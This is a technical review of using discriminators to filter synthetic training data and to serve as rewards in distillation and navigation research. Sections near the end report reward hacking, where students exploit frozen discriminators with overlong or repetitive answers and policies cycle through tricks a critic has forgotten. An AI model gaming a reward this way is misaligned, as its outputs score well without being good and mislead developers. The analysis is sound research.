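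DAC-LLM is a version of CLIP trained with hard negatives and extra captions from a language model. It scored the original caption higher than one with a wrong word in 87.6% of cases, compared with 61.6% for ordinary CLIP. When both the original and the hard positive had to score higher than the wrong caption, accuracy dropped to 48.9% for DAC-LLM and 46.8% for CLIP, shrinking DAC-LLM's advantage from 26 points to 2.

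| Caption | CLIP | DAC-LLM | CLIP trained with hard negatives and hard positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.234 | 0.160 | 0.232 |
| Wrong word | 0.226 | 0.134 | 0.220 |
| Different but correct word | 0.229 | 0.131 | 0.231 |

DAC-LLM scored correct rewordings slightly below wrong captions. It also scored the original captions nearly a third lower than CLIP did, so a filter with a cutoff chosen for CLIP would discard many good captions.

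The last column shows Kamath and colleagues' remedy. They gave each of 591,753 captions one hard negative and one hard positive, using Llama 2 70B to write the positives. On replaced words, adding the hard positives raised accuracy on the stricter test from 55.7% to 58.0%, but lowered it on the ordinary test from 73.9% to 69.0%. That is a modest gain for so much generated text. The benefit also transferred poorly between kinds of edit. A model trained only on word swaps, both correct and incorrect, scored 51.6% on the stricter test for replaced words, so developers probably need hard positives for every kind of edit they use in negatives.

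Ordinary paraphrases may not be a substitute for hard positives, which are minimal edits that stay correct. When an earlier project added paraphrases to training with hard negatives, accuracy on the stricter test barely changed for replaced words and fell from 61.6% to 45.4% for swaps. Kamath and colleagues suggest that such paraphrases differ too much from the original to show which small changes matter. Zhao and colleagues' back-translated instructions helped, but their test contained no hard positives, so it couldn't detect oversensitivity to harmless edits. Hard positives for navigation would be easy to write, for example by changing "go straight" to "proceed forward".

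### Human labels

Having people label real generator errors avoids both the traces that rules leave and the need to guess what the errors look like. Labelling can be expensive, but not always prohibitively so. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé needed about 30 minutes to mark the wrong words in 10 instructions. They estimated that paying crowd workers $15 an hour to label about 12,000 instructions would take 600 hours and cost $9,000. At that rate, labelling an instruction takes about two thirds as long as writing one for R2R did. The labels can also go out of date when the generator or the dataset changes, as Goyal and Durrett's results on a second news dataset suggest.

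A smaller set of labels can still help developers choose between discriminators trained on negatives that take less work to produce. Zhao and colleagues selected the best version of their discriminator using people's attempts to follow instructions in one set of houses, then tested it on another set. Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé set their detector's threshold with labels from 20 paths, about an hour's work for each annotator at three minutes per instruction.

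## Does filtering with a discriminator improve the trained model?

A discriminator with a good AUC can still choose poor training data. The direct check is to train one model on the examples it selects and another on a random sample of the same size, and compare them. Without the random sample, we can't tell whether the selection helped.

Huang and colleagues scored the speaker's synthetic pairs with their best discriminator, which was trained on easy negatives first. The pairs averaged 0.50, compared with 0.68 for human instructions in familiar houses, which fits the researchers' impression that the speaker's data was worse. But human instructions in new houses averaged only 0.38. People presumably describe both sets of houses about equally well, so the score partly reflects how familiar the surroundings are. This is less of a problem for filtering because the speaker's paths all run through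 training houses, but a pair could still score high because the room is easy to recognise rather than because the instruction is good.

### Training on synthetic pairs alone

Huang and colleagues trained navigation agents on 1%, 2% or 5% of the speaker's pairs, without any human instructions. They chose the pairs in five ways. The table shows how often each agent succeeded in new houses.

| Pairs used for training | 1% | 2% | 5% |
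| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-scoring | 20.4% | 22.3% | 24.6% |
| Random, from the top 40% | 22.6% | 25.6% | 27.7% |
| Random, from the whole set | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.2% |
| Random, from the bottom 40% | 19.7% | 20.5% | 22.1% |
| Lowest-scoring | 15.4% | 17.5% | 20.1% |

The score contains some useful information, since random pairs from the top 40% beat random pairs from the bottom 40% by 3 to 6 points. But at every sample size, the highest-scoring pairs did worse than a random sample. The top 5% gave about the same result as a random 2%, so strict selection cancelled out the benefit of having more than twice as much data.

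Huang and colleagues attribute this to lost diversity. The highest-scoring pairs may cover the same few kinds of room in the same few phrases, while a random draw from the top 40% is more varied. However, they did not measure the variety of the selected pairs. Another possible explanation is that the discriminator relies partly on a shortcut. The highest-scoring pairs could then be the ones that fit the shortcut best, and a random draw from the top 40% would contain a smaller share of them.

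It's also uncertain whether the gentler filter helped. Random pairs from the top 40% beat random pairs from the whole set by only 0.5, 1.3 and 0.5 points. The test has 2,349 instructions, so each success rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points, not counting differences between training runs. On the success measure that penalises detours, the unfiltered random sample did better at 1% and 5%. The evidence that the lowest-scoring pairs are harmful, or at least much less useful, is stronger than the evidence that the highest-scoring ones are especially good.

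### Adding synthetic pairs to human data

In practice, developers would use the synthetic pairs alongside the human ones, so Huang and colleagues also trained agents on the full human training set plus some share of the speaker's pairs, taking the highest-scoring first.

| Synthetic pairs added | Success in new houses | Success in familiar houses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.1% | 46.1% |
| Top 1% | 35.2% | 45.3% |
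| Top 5% | 36.0% | 44.8% |
| Top 40% | 36.5% | 49.1% |
| All | 36.0% | 51.9% |

In new houses, the top-scoring 1% of the synthetic data, fewer than 2,000 pairs, produced 3.1 points of the 3.9-point gain from the whole set. Huang and colleagues conclude that a small, high-scoring fraction provides most of the benefit. The results show that most of the synthetic data was redundant for performance in new houses, but they don't show that the discriminator found the valuable part. This experiment didn't include a random 1%, which might have worked just as well, and in the synthetic-only experiment a random 1% did better than the top 1%. In familiar houses, though, the agent trained on everything did 6.6 points better than the one trained on the top 1%.

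The discriminator may have been more useful as a source of trained weights than as a filter. When Huang and colleagues started an agent from its encoders, success in new houses rose from 36.0% to 39.1%, about the same gain as the top 1% had given. (They first retrained the path encoder to process locations in one direction only, as the agent's does.) The agent did slightly worse in familiar houses and took less direct routes in new ones, but this approach avoids the diversity problem because it discards no data.

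### Why another filter beat random selection

Zhao and colleagues did include the random control. They ranked about 170,000 of the speaker's pairs with their own discriminator, trained agents on different top fractions of the ranking, and compared them with agents trained on random samples of the same size. The agents trained on top-ranked pairs consistently did better, and their advantage was larger when they trained only on synthetic pairs than when they also had the human data. Each result was an average over three training runs, and the results were published as a graph without exact figures.

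This contradicts Huang and colleagues' finding that a random sample beats the top-scoring pairs. The most likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues had a better discriminator. Its AUC on the human-labelled test was 73.7%, while Huang and colleagues' architecture, retrained on similar negatives, was barely above chance. Strict selection always reduces variety, and it brings little benefit in return if the score is a poor guide to whether an instruction is correct.

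The scoring formulas could also matter. Huang and colleagues' score depends mostly on the worst-matched word, so an instruction with fewer words has fewer chances to score badly. The top 1% by this score could therefore contain many short, simple instructions. Zhao and colleagues' model compares one vector for the whole instruction with one for the whole path, which avoids this bias. Checking the length and vocabulary of the selected pairs would test this, but neither team reports them.

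Zhao and colleagues also used a stronger agent, which succeeded 45% of the time in new houses when trained on all the human and synthetic data, compared with 36% for Huang and colleagues' agent. A stronger agent may need less repetition or learn better from accurate instructions. Zhao and colleagues compared the top fractions only with random fractions of the whole set, so a random draw from their top 40% might have done even better.

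### Rewriting the rejects

A filter doesn't have to reduce variety if the developer replaces what it rejects. Wang and colleagues, who used a navigation agent as their filter, did this in repeated rounds:

1. Train a generator on the human R2R pairs and have it write instructions for about 3 million paths.
2. Train an agent on those instructions and then have it follow each one.
3. Keep an instruction if the agent's route closely matches the intended path.
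4. Retrain the generator on instructions that the agent followed perfectly, and have it rewrite the rejected ones.
5. Train the agent on the improved set and repeat.

Every path stays in the dataset no matter how often its instruction fails, whereas a top 1% filter removes 99% of the instructions and probably most of the paths.

The table shows the agent's success rate in new houses and the SPICE score of the generator's instructions. The baseline used older synthetic datasets.

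| Round | Agent's success rate | Generator's SPICE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 78.6% | 21.8 |
| 1: new generator, unfiltered data | 82.4% | 23.7 |
| 2: after filtering and rewriting | 83.6% | 25.2 |
| 3: after a second pass | 84.4% | 25.7 |

Most of the agent's improvement came from a better generator, before any filtering. The two filtered rounds added another 2 points, some of which could come from extra training, because each round started from the previous round's weights. The experiment had no control in which the generator rewrote randomly selected instructions.

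The filter seems to have mattered more for the generator. Its SPICE score was 23.7 without added synthetic instructions, and 23.5 or 23.6 when it also trained on unfiltered instructions from either of two older synthetic datasets. Adding the filtered instructions instead raised the score to 25.2. Different models wrote the older and the filtered instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect. Variety mattered too, as filtered instructions from 100 houses raised the score only to 23.9, and it rose steadily as Wang and colleagues added more houses.

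Filtering with an agent is circular. An instruction can fail because it is wrong or because the agent isn't good enough to follow it, and the filter rejects it in either case. The agent could therefore miss the difficult examples it most needs to learn from. Rewriting the instruction limits the loss of difficult paths, but the new instruction may be easier.

### Quality classifiers for web text

Filtering with discriminators is most common in preparing text for large language models. Most of this text comes from web pages, and people wrote much of it, but the method is the same as for synthetic data. Nait Saada and colleagues found the puzzling result that strict filtering could improve accuracy on ARC-Easy, a benchmark of science questions, even though it moved the data away from the curated positives.

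To find out why, they divided one curated dataset into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring tenth and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring tenth. The lowest-scoring documents most resembled the web crawl, so the classifier had in effect filtered the curated set as well. Training an existing model further on the top tenth improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, while training it on the same amount of text from the whole curated set did not.

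As an alternative to filtering, they tested resampling the web text to match the curated set, which gave lower accuracy on ARC-Easy. Resampling did better only when the positives were ARC-Easy questions themselves. They conclude that quality classifiers help mainly by removing bad text rather than by finding text like the positives. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that avoiding the lowest-scoring pairs mattered more than choosing the highest-scoring ones.

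Another of their experiments is less convincing. Their "high-quality" set was the top 20% of the web crawl according to an earlier classifier. They used this set as the positives for a second classifier and trained a model on the top 1% of pages. They report that this model scored 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained directly on the "high-quality" set. The result shows that a second, stricter filter can beat a looser one, but not that filtered web pages are better than text carefully curated by people.

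They also tested whether the classifier measures quality more generally. They reasoned that a model trained on clean data might handle dirty data better than a model trained on the dirty data itself. This happened when they made text dirty by shuffling the words in some documents, but not when the datasets differed only in their classifier scores. They suggest that the score mostly reflects style and subject, and that selecting for these can help on particular benchmarks without making the text better for every purpose.

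The amount of data may explain why keeping the top 1% worked for web text but not for Huang and colleagues' navigation data. The web crawl contained 32 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so 1% is around 320 billion, and Nait Saada and colleagues always kept enough to train without repeating any text. The top 1% of the speaker's pairs contained fewer than 2,000 short instructions.

### Filtering for realism

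Some filters use generator outputs as the negatives, so they select outputs that resemble real examples. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used one such filter to improve the automatic grading of school science answers. Students still learning English rarely got the top score, and their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of the data. Grading models tended to underrate such answers. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite other students' top-scoring answers in the style of English learners. They then trained a discriminator to tell real answers from rewritten ones and kept only the rewrites it gave at least a 60% chance of being real.

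They measured unfairness by how much the model widened the gap between the two groups' average scores, compared with human graders. On one test question, adding unfiltered rewrites reduced this from 0.0134 to 0.0012, and filtering them reduced it slightly further, to 0.0009. On another, unfiltered rewrites reduced it from 0.0279 to 0.0154, and filtering reduced it to 0.0079. Even this larger improvement from filtering was about half the standard deviation between training runs, so ten runs are not enough to be confident in it. Overall grading accuracy changed by about 0.2 points at most.

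The filter helped more on a question for which GPT-4o had written more poor answers. Unfiltered rewrites barely reduced how much the model widened the gap in top-score rates (from 0.0073 to 0.0071), while filtered rewrites reduced it to 0.0031. A realism filter can therefore be useful when bad outputs also look artificial. But it cannot directly check whether an answer deserves its score, so a rewrite that sounds like a student but omits an essential fact could pass and enter the training data as a top-scoring answer.

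A realism discriminator can also improve the data without discarding anything. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) generated examples of misuse for two financial applications, a search engine for financial reports and a chatbot for customer questions, and trained small models to detect them. A language model, acting as the discriminator, compared each synthetic message with a real one and explained which features gave the synthetic message away. Another model used the explanations to revise the generator's prompt. On real messages to the search engine, the detector had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.92 for attempts to manipulate the system, compared with 0.86 without the prompt revisions. For off-topic questions to the chatbot, the figures were 0.66 and 0.45, though that test contained only 46 off-topic messages.

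All the real messages were harmless and all the synthetic ones were violations, so this discriminator could tell them apart by harmfulness instead of realism. It drifted towards doing so when Lakara and colleagues let the process revise the discriminator's prompt too, so they kept that prompt fixed.

### Repeated training on mixed data

A realism filter has a different purpose when real and synthetic data are already mixed, as on the web. If each new model trains partly on the output of the last one, errors can accumulate over the generations, a problem known as model collapse. One possible solution is a classifier that removes synthetic text. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) works out how such a classifier changes the data.

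Suppose each round has $n$ examples, of which a share $\alpha$ is real and the rest come from the previous model. The classifier wrongly discards a share $e_1$ of the real examples and wrongly keeps a share $e_2$ of the synthetic ones. After filtering, the real share and the expected number of examples are

$$\tilde\alpha = \frac{\alpha(1-e_1)}{\alpha(1-e_1)+(1-\alpha)e_2}, \qquad \tilde n = \big[\alpha(1-e_1)+(1-\alpha)e_2\big]\,n$$

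Filtering multiplies the ratio of real to synthetic examples by $(1-e_1)/e_2$, where $e_1$ is the fraction of real examples the discriminator rejects and $e_2$ is the fraction of synthetic examples it keeps. The ratio rises only if $e_1+e_2<1$. A classifier that guesses at random has $e_1=e_2=0.5$, so it leaves the ratio unchanged and discards half the data.

For example, a dataset might contain 250 real and 750 synthetic examples. If the classifier keeps 80% of the real examples and 40% of the synthetic ones, 200 real and 300 synthetic examples remain. The real share rises from 25% to 40%, but the dataset shrinks by half.

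Whether that is a good trade depends on the model's error. Bakshi and Chakraborty studied a very simple language model that estimates the probability of each possible next word in a fixed context. If $R_t$ is its expected squared error in round $t$, and $n$ and $\alpha$ stay constant, then

$$R_t = \frac{c}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}(1-\alpha)^2 R_{t-1}, \qquad R_\infty = \frac{c}{n-(n-1)(1-\alpha)^2}$$

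where $c$ depends only on the true probabilities and $R_\infty$ is the error after many rounds. The term $c/n$ is the new sampling error in each round, and the other term is the error inherited from the previous model. Filtering reduces the inherited error by raising $\alpha$, but increases the sampling error by lowering $n$. Putting the example into the formula gives these results:

| Data used in each round | Real | Synthetic | Long-run error (no filter = 1) |
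| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 250 | 750 | 1.00 |
| Filter from the example | 200 | 300 | 1.37 |
| Perfect filter | 250 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Filter from the example, with twice as much raw data | 400 | 600 | 0.68 |

The filter increases the long-run error, and a perfect filter increases it more. In this model, the synthetic examples have no systematic faults and carry information about the real data from earlier rounds, so removing them loses that information. The formula implies that discarding real or synthetic examples from a fixed pool always increases the long-run error.

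As the last row shows, filtering helps when a developer has plenty of raw data but can train on only 1,000 examples, because the filter can select 1,000 with a higher real share. If the developer could train on all 2,000, the relative error would be about 0.50, so skipping the filter would again be better.

Real generators have systematic faults, such as the speaker's garbled middles, that don't average out with more examples, so removing the faulty examples should help more than the simple model suggests. The formula for $\tilde\alpha$ also assumes that the classifier's mistakes don't depend on an example's content. Under that assumption, a filter can't improve an entirely synthetic dataset, because $\alpha$ starts at zero and stays there. A filter for synthetic navigation data can help only by telling the generator's good outputs from its bad ones, which is a different task from telling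 real data from synthetic.

Realism filters also become weaker as generators improve. A filter can err by discarding real examples or by keeping synthetic ones, and the rates of these two errors can't sum to less than $1-\mathrm{TV}$, where TV is the total variation distance between the real and generated distributions (0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap). If the distance is 0.1, a filter that discards 20% of the real examples must keep at least 70% of the synthetic ones. If 25% of the examples were real before filtering, at most 27.6% would be real afterward.

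### Realism, correctness and usefulness

An example can be realistic without being correct, and correct without being useful for training. Wu and colleagues tried to measure usefulness directly. If a model with parameters $\theta$ takes a small training step of size $\eta$ on a synthetic example $s$ and ends up with parameters $\theta'$, its loss on real data falls by approximately

$$L_{\text{real}}(\theta)-L_{\text{real}}(\theta') \approx \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{real}}(\theta)^{\top}\nabla \ell(s;\theta)$$

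where $\ell(s;\theta)$ is the loss on the synthetic example. The product on the right is large when the synthetic example and the real data push the model strongly in the same direction. The method needs no negatives, and an example's score can change during training.

The advertising system they tested shows how realistic data can be wrong. It predicted whether someone who saw an advert would then buy something, install an app or sign up. Privacy restrictions often hide which advert led to a purchase, so the researchers created extra training examples by pairing real purchases with adverts the customer had probably seen. The purchases and adverts were real, but some of the pairs were wrong. This is the same kind of error as a fluent instruction attached to the wrong path, and a discriminator that judged the parts separately would miss it.

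| Synthetic data used | Share discarded | Change in prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 0 (reference) |
| All | 0% | +0.211% |
| Random selection | 30% | +0.118% |
| Random selection | 70% | +0.023% |
| Wu and colleagues' filter | 36% | −0.096% |

Training on all the synthetic data made the model worse, and removing some of the data at random only reduced the harm. Filtering with the discriminator kept nearly two thirds of the data and made the model better. The changes were small, but Wu and colleagues say earlier work on similar systems treated an improvement of 0.02% as significant.

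Filtering mattered less when the synthetic data was already useful. In an experiment on turning questions into database queries, a model trained only on real examples answered 57.1% correctly. Adding all the synthetic examples raised this to 64.8%, and removing about a fifth of them with the filter raised it to 65.7%. Removing the same number at random instead gave 64.1%.

Even when scores directly estimated usefulness, choosing the highest-scoring data worked less well than choosing data with moderate scores. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier for 20 epochs, then continued from the same point with synthetic batches that had low, moderate or high scores. The high-scoring batches gave the best accuracy early on, but after 30 steps their accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 59.9% for moderate batches. The estimate holds only for a small step from the model's current state, so it doesn't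 reliably predict the effect of many steps. Their filter therefore keeps whole batches with moderate scores and looks for individual examples to remove only when a batch scores unusually low or high.

Incorrect data can also be useful. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people following instructions from Fried's speaker reached the goal in only 42% of attempts, even in familiar houses. Yet adding all of that speaker's training pairs raised Huang and colleagues' agent from 32.1% to 36.0% in new houses. An instruction with a garbled middle can still teach an agent what "stop next to the bed" looks like, but the same pair would be a bad example for training another speaker, which would learn to make similar errors.

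Wang and colleagues' choices reflect this difference. They trained their agent on several varied instructions per path and tolerated small deviations from the route. They trained the generator on just the most probable instruction for each path, and only if the agent had followed it perfectly. Training the generator on more varied instructions lowered its SPICE score from 25.2 to 24.8.

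## What happens when the discriminator's score becomes a reward?

Developers can use the discriminator's score to train the generator instead of using it to discard poor outputs. The generator writes several outputs, the discriminator scores them, and a reinforcement learning update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. This is riskier than filtering, which only selects from a fixed pool, because the generator learns to produce whatever scores well, even if the high score comes from a flaw in the discriminator.

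Suppose 0.1% of a generator's outputs exploit such a flaw and get the highest scores. A filter that keeps the top 10% keeps all of them, so their share rises to at most 1%. Rewards have no such ceiling. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive what happens if training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original generator. The best generator then has the distribution

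$$\pi^*(a\mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\,\pi_0(a\mid q)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a,q)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0(a\mid q)$ is the original probability of answer $a$ to question $q$, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(q)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $\beta$ is 1 and the exploit's reward is 10 higher than that of any other output, its share becomes

$$\frac{0.001\,e^{10}}{0.001\,e^{10}+0.999} \approx 0.96$$

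Cai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 in their experiments, so a reward advantage of only 0.01 would have the same effect. Training normally stops well short of this optimum, and an update can reinforce an exploit only if the generator sometimes produces it.

Repeated filtering carries some of the same risk. If a developer retrains the generator on the filtered outputs and filters again, the exploit's share could grow from 0.1% to 1%, 10% and then 100% over three rounds, assuming each new generator reproduces the mix it trained on.

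Huang and colleagues used their navigation score as a filter, but a speaker rewarded with it could exploit it. In the earlier example, the path ended in a study but the instruction ended in a kitchen, and the pair scored 0.47. The speaker could raise the score to 2.61 by leaving out the kitchen. Changing "kitchen" to "study" would also give 2.61, so the reward wouldn't favour the useful instruction over one that leaves out where to stop.

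Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) document a real case of this kind of amplification in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. They trained a "student" language model with a reward based on the probability that a larger, fixed "teacher" model assigned to each word the student wrote. Before training, 4.2% of the student's answers to competition maths problems were severely repetitive and 4.1% hit the length limit. After training, 38.0% were severely repetitive and 99.4% hit the limit. None of the teacher's own answers were severely repetitive and only 2.1% hit the limit, so the teacher was giving high scores to text it would hardly ever write itself.

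Leaving answers that hit the limit out of the updates reduced the problem and raised average accuracy by 3.1 points. With a different teacher and student, the same method raised accuracy from 20.9% to 37.1% and caused no severe repetition. Even then, once Cui and colleagues had drawn enough answers from the original student, they found no problem that only the trained student could solve. The reward made good answers more frequent, apparently without adding new ones.

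### Earlier adversarial methods

In GANs, the discriminator keeps training along with the generator, so a trick that fools it may stop working after the next update. Adversarial imitation learning, which dates from 2016, applies the same design to behaviour. A discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from those of an agent, such as a robot controller, and the agent gets a reward for acting like the expert. The reward is often the discriminator's log-odds. The method helps when demonstrations are easier to collect than a reward is to define. However, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* that the score may extrapolate poorly if the agent moves far from the demonstrations. They therefore also train their agent to copy target actions from a model of the expert.

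*AIGeN* brought adversarial training to navigation instructions. Its discriminator takes the views along a path, the names of objects in them and an instruction, and classifies the instruction as real or generated. Its negatives were all generator outputs, never human instructions paired with the wrong path, so it could in principle have classified instructions by their writing alone, without using the images.

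The adversarial stage greatly expanded the generator's vocabulary. On the training paths of REVERIE, a dataset whose instructions ask for a particular object, the human instructions contain 3,675 distinct words. The generator used 2,970 before adversarial training and 14,783 after it, in roughly the same amount of text as the human instructions. The paper counts this as a gain in diversity. But correct instructions for the same paths probably wouldn't need four times as many distinct words as people used, so some of the new words may be errors. Adding the final generator's instructions to the training data improved a navigation agent. The paper doesn't report how the agent would have done with instructions from before the adversarial stage, so the discriminator's contribution is unknown.

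### Generative Adversarial Distillation

A more recent method uses a discriminator for distillation, which means training a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. Developers often have access only to the teacher's text, not the probabilities behind it, so they usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. This gives the student no feedback on its own answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, introduces Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which gets that feedback from a discriminator.

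The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which answered 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an extra layer that outputs one score for a whole answer. Training has five steps:

1. Fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data, while training the discriminator to tell the two models' answers apart.
2. Have the student write eight answers to each prompt.
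3. Use the discriminator's scores as rewards, making answers that beat the average of their group more probable and the others less so.
4. Train the discriminator to score the teacher's answer above each of the eight student answers.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for two more passes through the data.

The discriminator's loss for a prompt $x$, a teacher answer $y_t$ and a student answer $y_s$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(x,y_t) - D(x,y_s)\big)$$

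where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small if the teacher's answer scores much higher.

A pairwise loss leaves an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, but it cancels here because step 3 only compares answers to the same prompt. Ye and colleagues also tried ordinary cross-entropy, which lowered the smallest student's score from 48.9 to 47.9.

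These scores come from GPT-4o, which compared each answer with a reference answer. A score of 50 means that the two were equally good.

| Student | Before distillation | Fine-tuned on teacher's answers | GAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7, slightly below the largest student. The student isn't necessarily the better model, because GPT-4o may have favoured longer answers, and the student's averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the fine-tuned version. In almost all comparisons, human raters preferred the GAD student's answer more than half the time and the other model's less than 30% of the time, though length could have influenced them too.

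### Frozen and co-trained discriminators

Ye and colleagues also tested a frozen discriminator. They fine-tuned a student for one pass, trained a discriminator on its outputs for two passes, and then used the discriminator as the reward without updating it further. After about 300 steps the student began to exploit it, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. They saw no such behaviour over thousands of steps with a co-trained discriminator, which they kept updating along with the student.

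The paper doesn't explain why the long answers scored well. Presumably few of the discriminator's negatives resembled them, because those negatives came from a student that had just learned to copy the teacher. Training would then have done nothing to lower the long answers' scores. A co-trained discriminator gets the student's long answers as negatives as soon as they appear. A discriminator trained only on rule-made negatives would have the same weakness as the frozen one, because the rules don't change when the generator does.

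GAD's stability is somewhat less certain because of how Ye and colleagues chose which saved version of each student to report. They took the one with the best GPT-4o score among those with an acceptable answer length. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the table's scores can't show whether a run drifted towards long answers at some other point.

### When the student is too easy to recognise

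Skipping the student's part of the joint warm-up, the first step of GAD, lowered the 7B student's GPT-4o score from 50.8 to 49.7. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which could easily tell the student's answers from the teacher's early in training. The untrained student's answers are in effect easy negatives. A few habits of style may be enough to recognise them, so training puts little pressure on the discriminator to learn subtler differences. If all eight answers in a group share those habits, their scores may differ mostly for reasons that have little to do with quality, but those differences still determine the student's update.

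Warming up the student makes its answers harder to recognise, and further training should make them harder still. Co-training can therefore supply harder negatives as the student improves, without anyone designing them.

Skipping the discriminator's warm-up did more damage, lowering the score to 49.0, slightly below fine-tuning alone. The cause was different: the student had already learned to imitate the teacher, but the discriminator hadn't yet been trained for its task and couldn't give useful feedback. Pairing the 3B student with a larger, 7B discriminator also lowered its score, from 48.9 to 47.8.

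A robotics experiment shows that a discriminator's accuracy reveals little about its value as a reward. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a robot controller to put objects on a plate, using a discriminator to compare its movements with a teacher's. In one early version, the discriminator reached 99.8% accuracy within a few steps, but the controller succeeded in 25.4% of trials, compared with 26.2% before training. Zhu and Wang then weakened the discriminator until its accuracy was between 70% and 80%, but the success rate stayed at about 26%.

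The eventual success rate was 76.6%. Much of the improvement may have come from larger updates to the controller, since an earlier run with a similar discriminator and a much lower learning rate had stayed at 26.2%. The final discriminator used only the positions of the robot's eight joints, so it couldn't detect where the object was or whether the robot was holding anything. The reward still worked because, on this task, a robot that moved like the teacher usually moved the object too.

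### Keeping old negatives

Co-training creates a new problem because the negatives change after every update. Ma and colleagues give the example of a student that can answer correctly, invent a fact or refuse to answer. If it switches from inventing facts to refusing, new batches contain only refusals as negatives. The discriminator may then stop penalising invented facts, and the student can start inventing them again.

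Their solution, persistent negatives, keeps some of the student's earlier answers. A pool stores 4,096 recent comparisons, each with a prompt, the teacher's answer and an answer from an earlier version of the student. Once the pool is full, half of every discriminator batch comes from it. These old comparisons replace new ones, so training the discriminator takes no extra compute. The student's own update uses only new answers.

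The pool makes the reward less sensitive to sudden changes in the student. In the earlier example with answers of types A and B, mixing in a pool with equal amounts of each raised the share of A among the negatives from 20% to 35% and narrowed the gap between the ideal scores. However, the reward then partly reflects answers the student no longer writes. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate if the reduction in random error outweighs this bias, but they assume this condition holds and do not measure it.

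Ma and colleagues compared persistent negatives with standard GAD on two students, using four sets of prompts and three language models as judges. Persistent negatives did better in all 24 combinations, and the average gain for each pairing of student and judge ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 points. The combinations overlap too much to count as 24 independent tests, but they also trained each student three times with each method.

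The evidence about stability is thinner and comes from one training run with each method. The discriminator's accuracy is how often it scored the teacher's answer above the student's newest one. With standard GAD, accuracy fell below 50% six times in 748 updates, and at those points the student's answers outscored the teacher's more often than not. With persistent negatives, it fell below 50% once, and its lowest value was 46.1%, compared with 41.4% for standard GAD. Accuracy averaged about 90% with both methods, so the student's answers remained easy to recognise for most of the training.

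Cai and colleagues' results make a stronger case for keeping old negatives. Their method, RARO, trains a language model to reason using only questions and expert answers. The same model acts as the policy, which answers questions, and as the critic, which compares the policy's answer with the expert's and either identifies the expert's or declares a tie. Half of the critic's examples come from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without the store, accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning on the expert answers (35.7%). The critic's performance also began to swing widely after around 300 steps without the store, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the policy cycling through tricks that the critic had forgotten. Eventually the critic declared a tie every time, and learning stopped.

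So co-training alone isn't always enough to prevent exploitation, even though standard GAD stayed stable without a store. The two methods differ in too many ways to say why. The stores also differ in how much history they keep. Ma and colleagues' pool covers only about 16 steps, so it can't protect against a trick that returns after a hundred, whereas RARO's keeps everything.

### Resemblance and correctness

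Even a discriminator that no student can exploit would measure resemblance to the teacher. Suppose the teacher makes a particular mistake on a question 5% of the time, the student makes it 1% of the time, and all their other answers are correct. The ideal score is the log of the density ratio, so the mistake scores $\log(0.05/0.01) = 1.6$ and a correct answer scores $\log(0.95/0.99) = -0.04$. Training on this reward would make the student repeat the mistake more often, until it was wrong as often as the teacher.

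The score can also depend mostly on style. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with human-written worked solutions. They first labelled every expert solution as good and every student solution as bad. Next, they counted a student solution as good if its final answer matched the expert's. Finally, they changed numbers and arithmetic signs in expert solutions and added these corrupted versions as negatives.

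| Labels used to train the discriminator | AUC for correct against incorrect solutions | Student's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert good, student bad | 62% | 31% |
| Matching student solutions also good | 77% | 56% |
| Corrupted expert solutions added as bad | 85% | 56% |

With the first set of labels, the reward was more strongly correlated with a solution's format (0.28) than with its correctness (0.18). With the last set, the correlation was 0.11 with format and 0.54 with correctness. The new labels put the student's writing in both classes, as Zhao, Nguyen and Daumé did with speaker instructions. The corrupted solutions do the same for the expert's writing. As a result, style no longer predicts the label well. The corruptions raised the discriminator's AUC, but again the higher AUC did not improve the student.

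Fanconi and colleagues also report cases in which the reward rose during training while accuracy didn't. This happened more often when they scored every word instead of the whole solution. On GSM8K, a 7B student reached 85.8% accuracy with one score per solution and 38.4% with a score for every word, compared with 70.1% from ordinary fine-tuning. They think scoring every word magnifies the discriminator's errors. The method beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset when they used the best scoring scheme for each.

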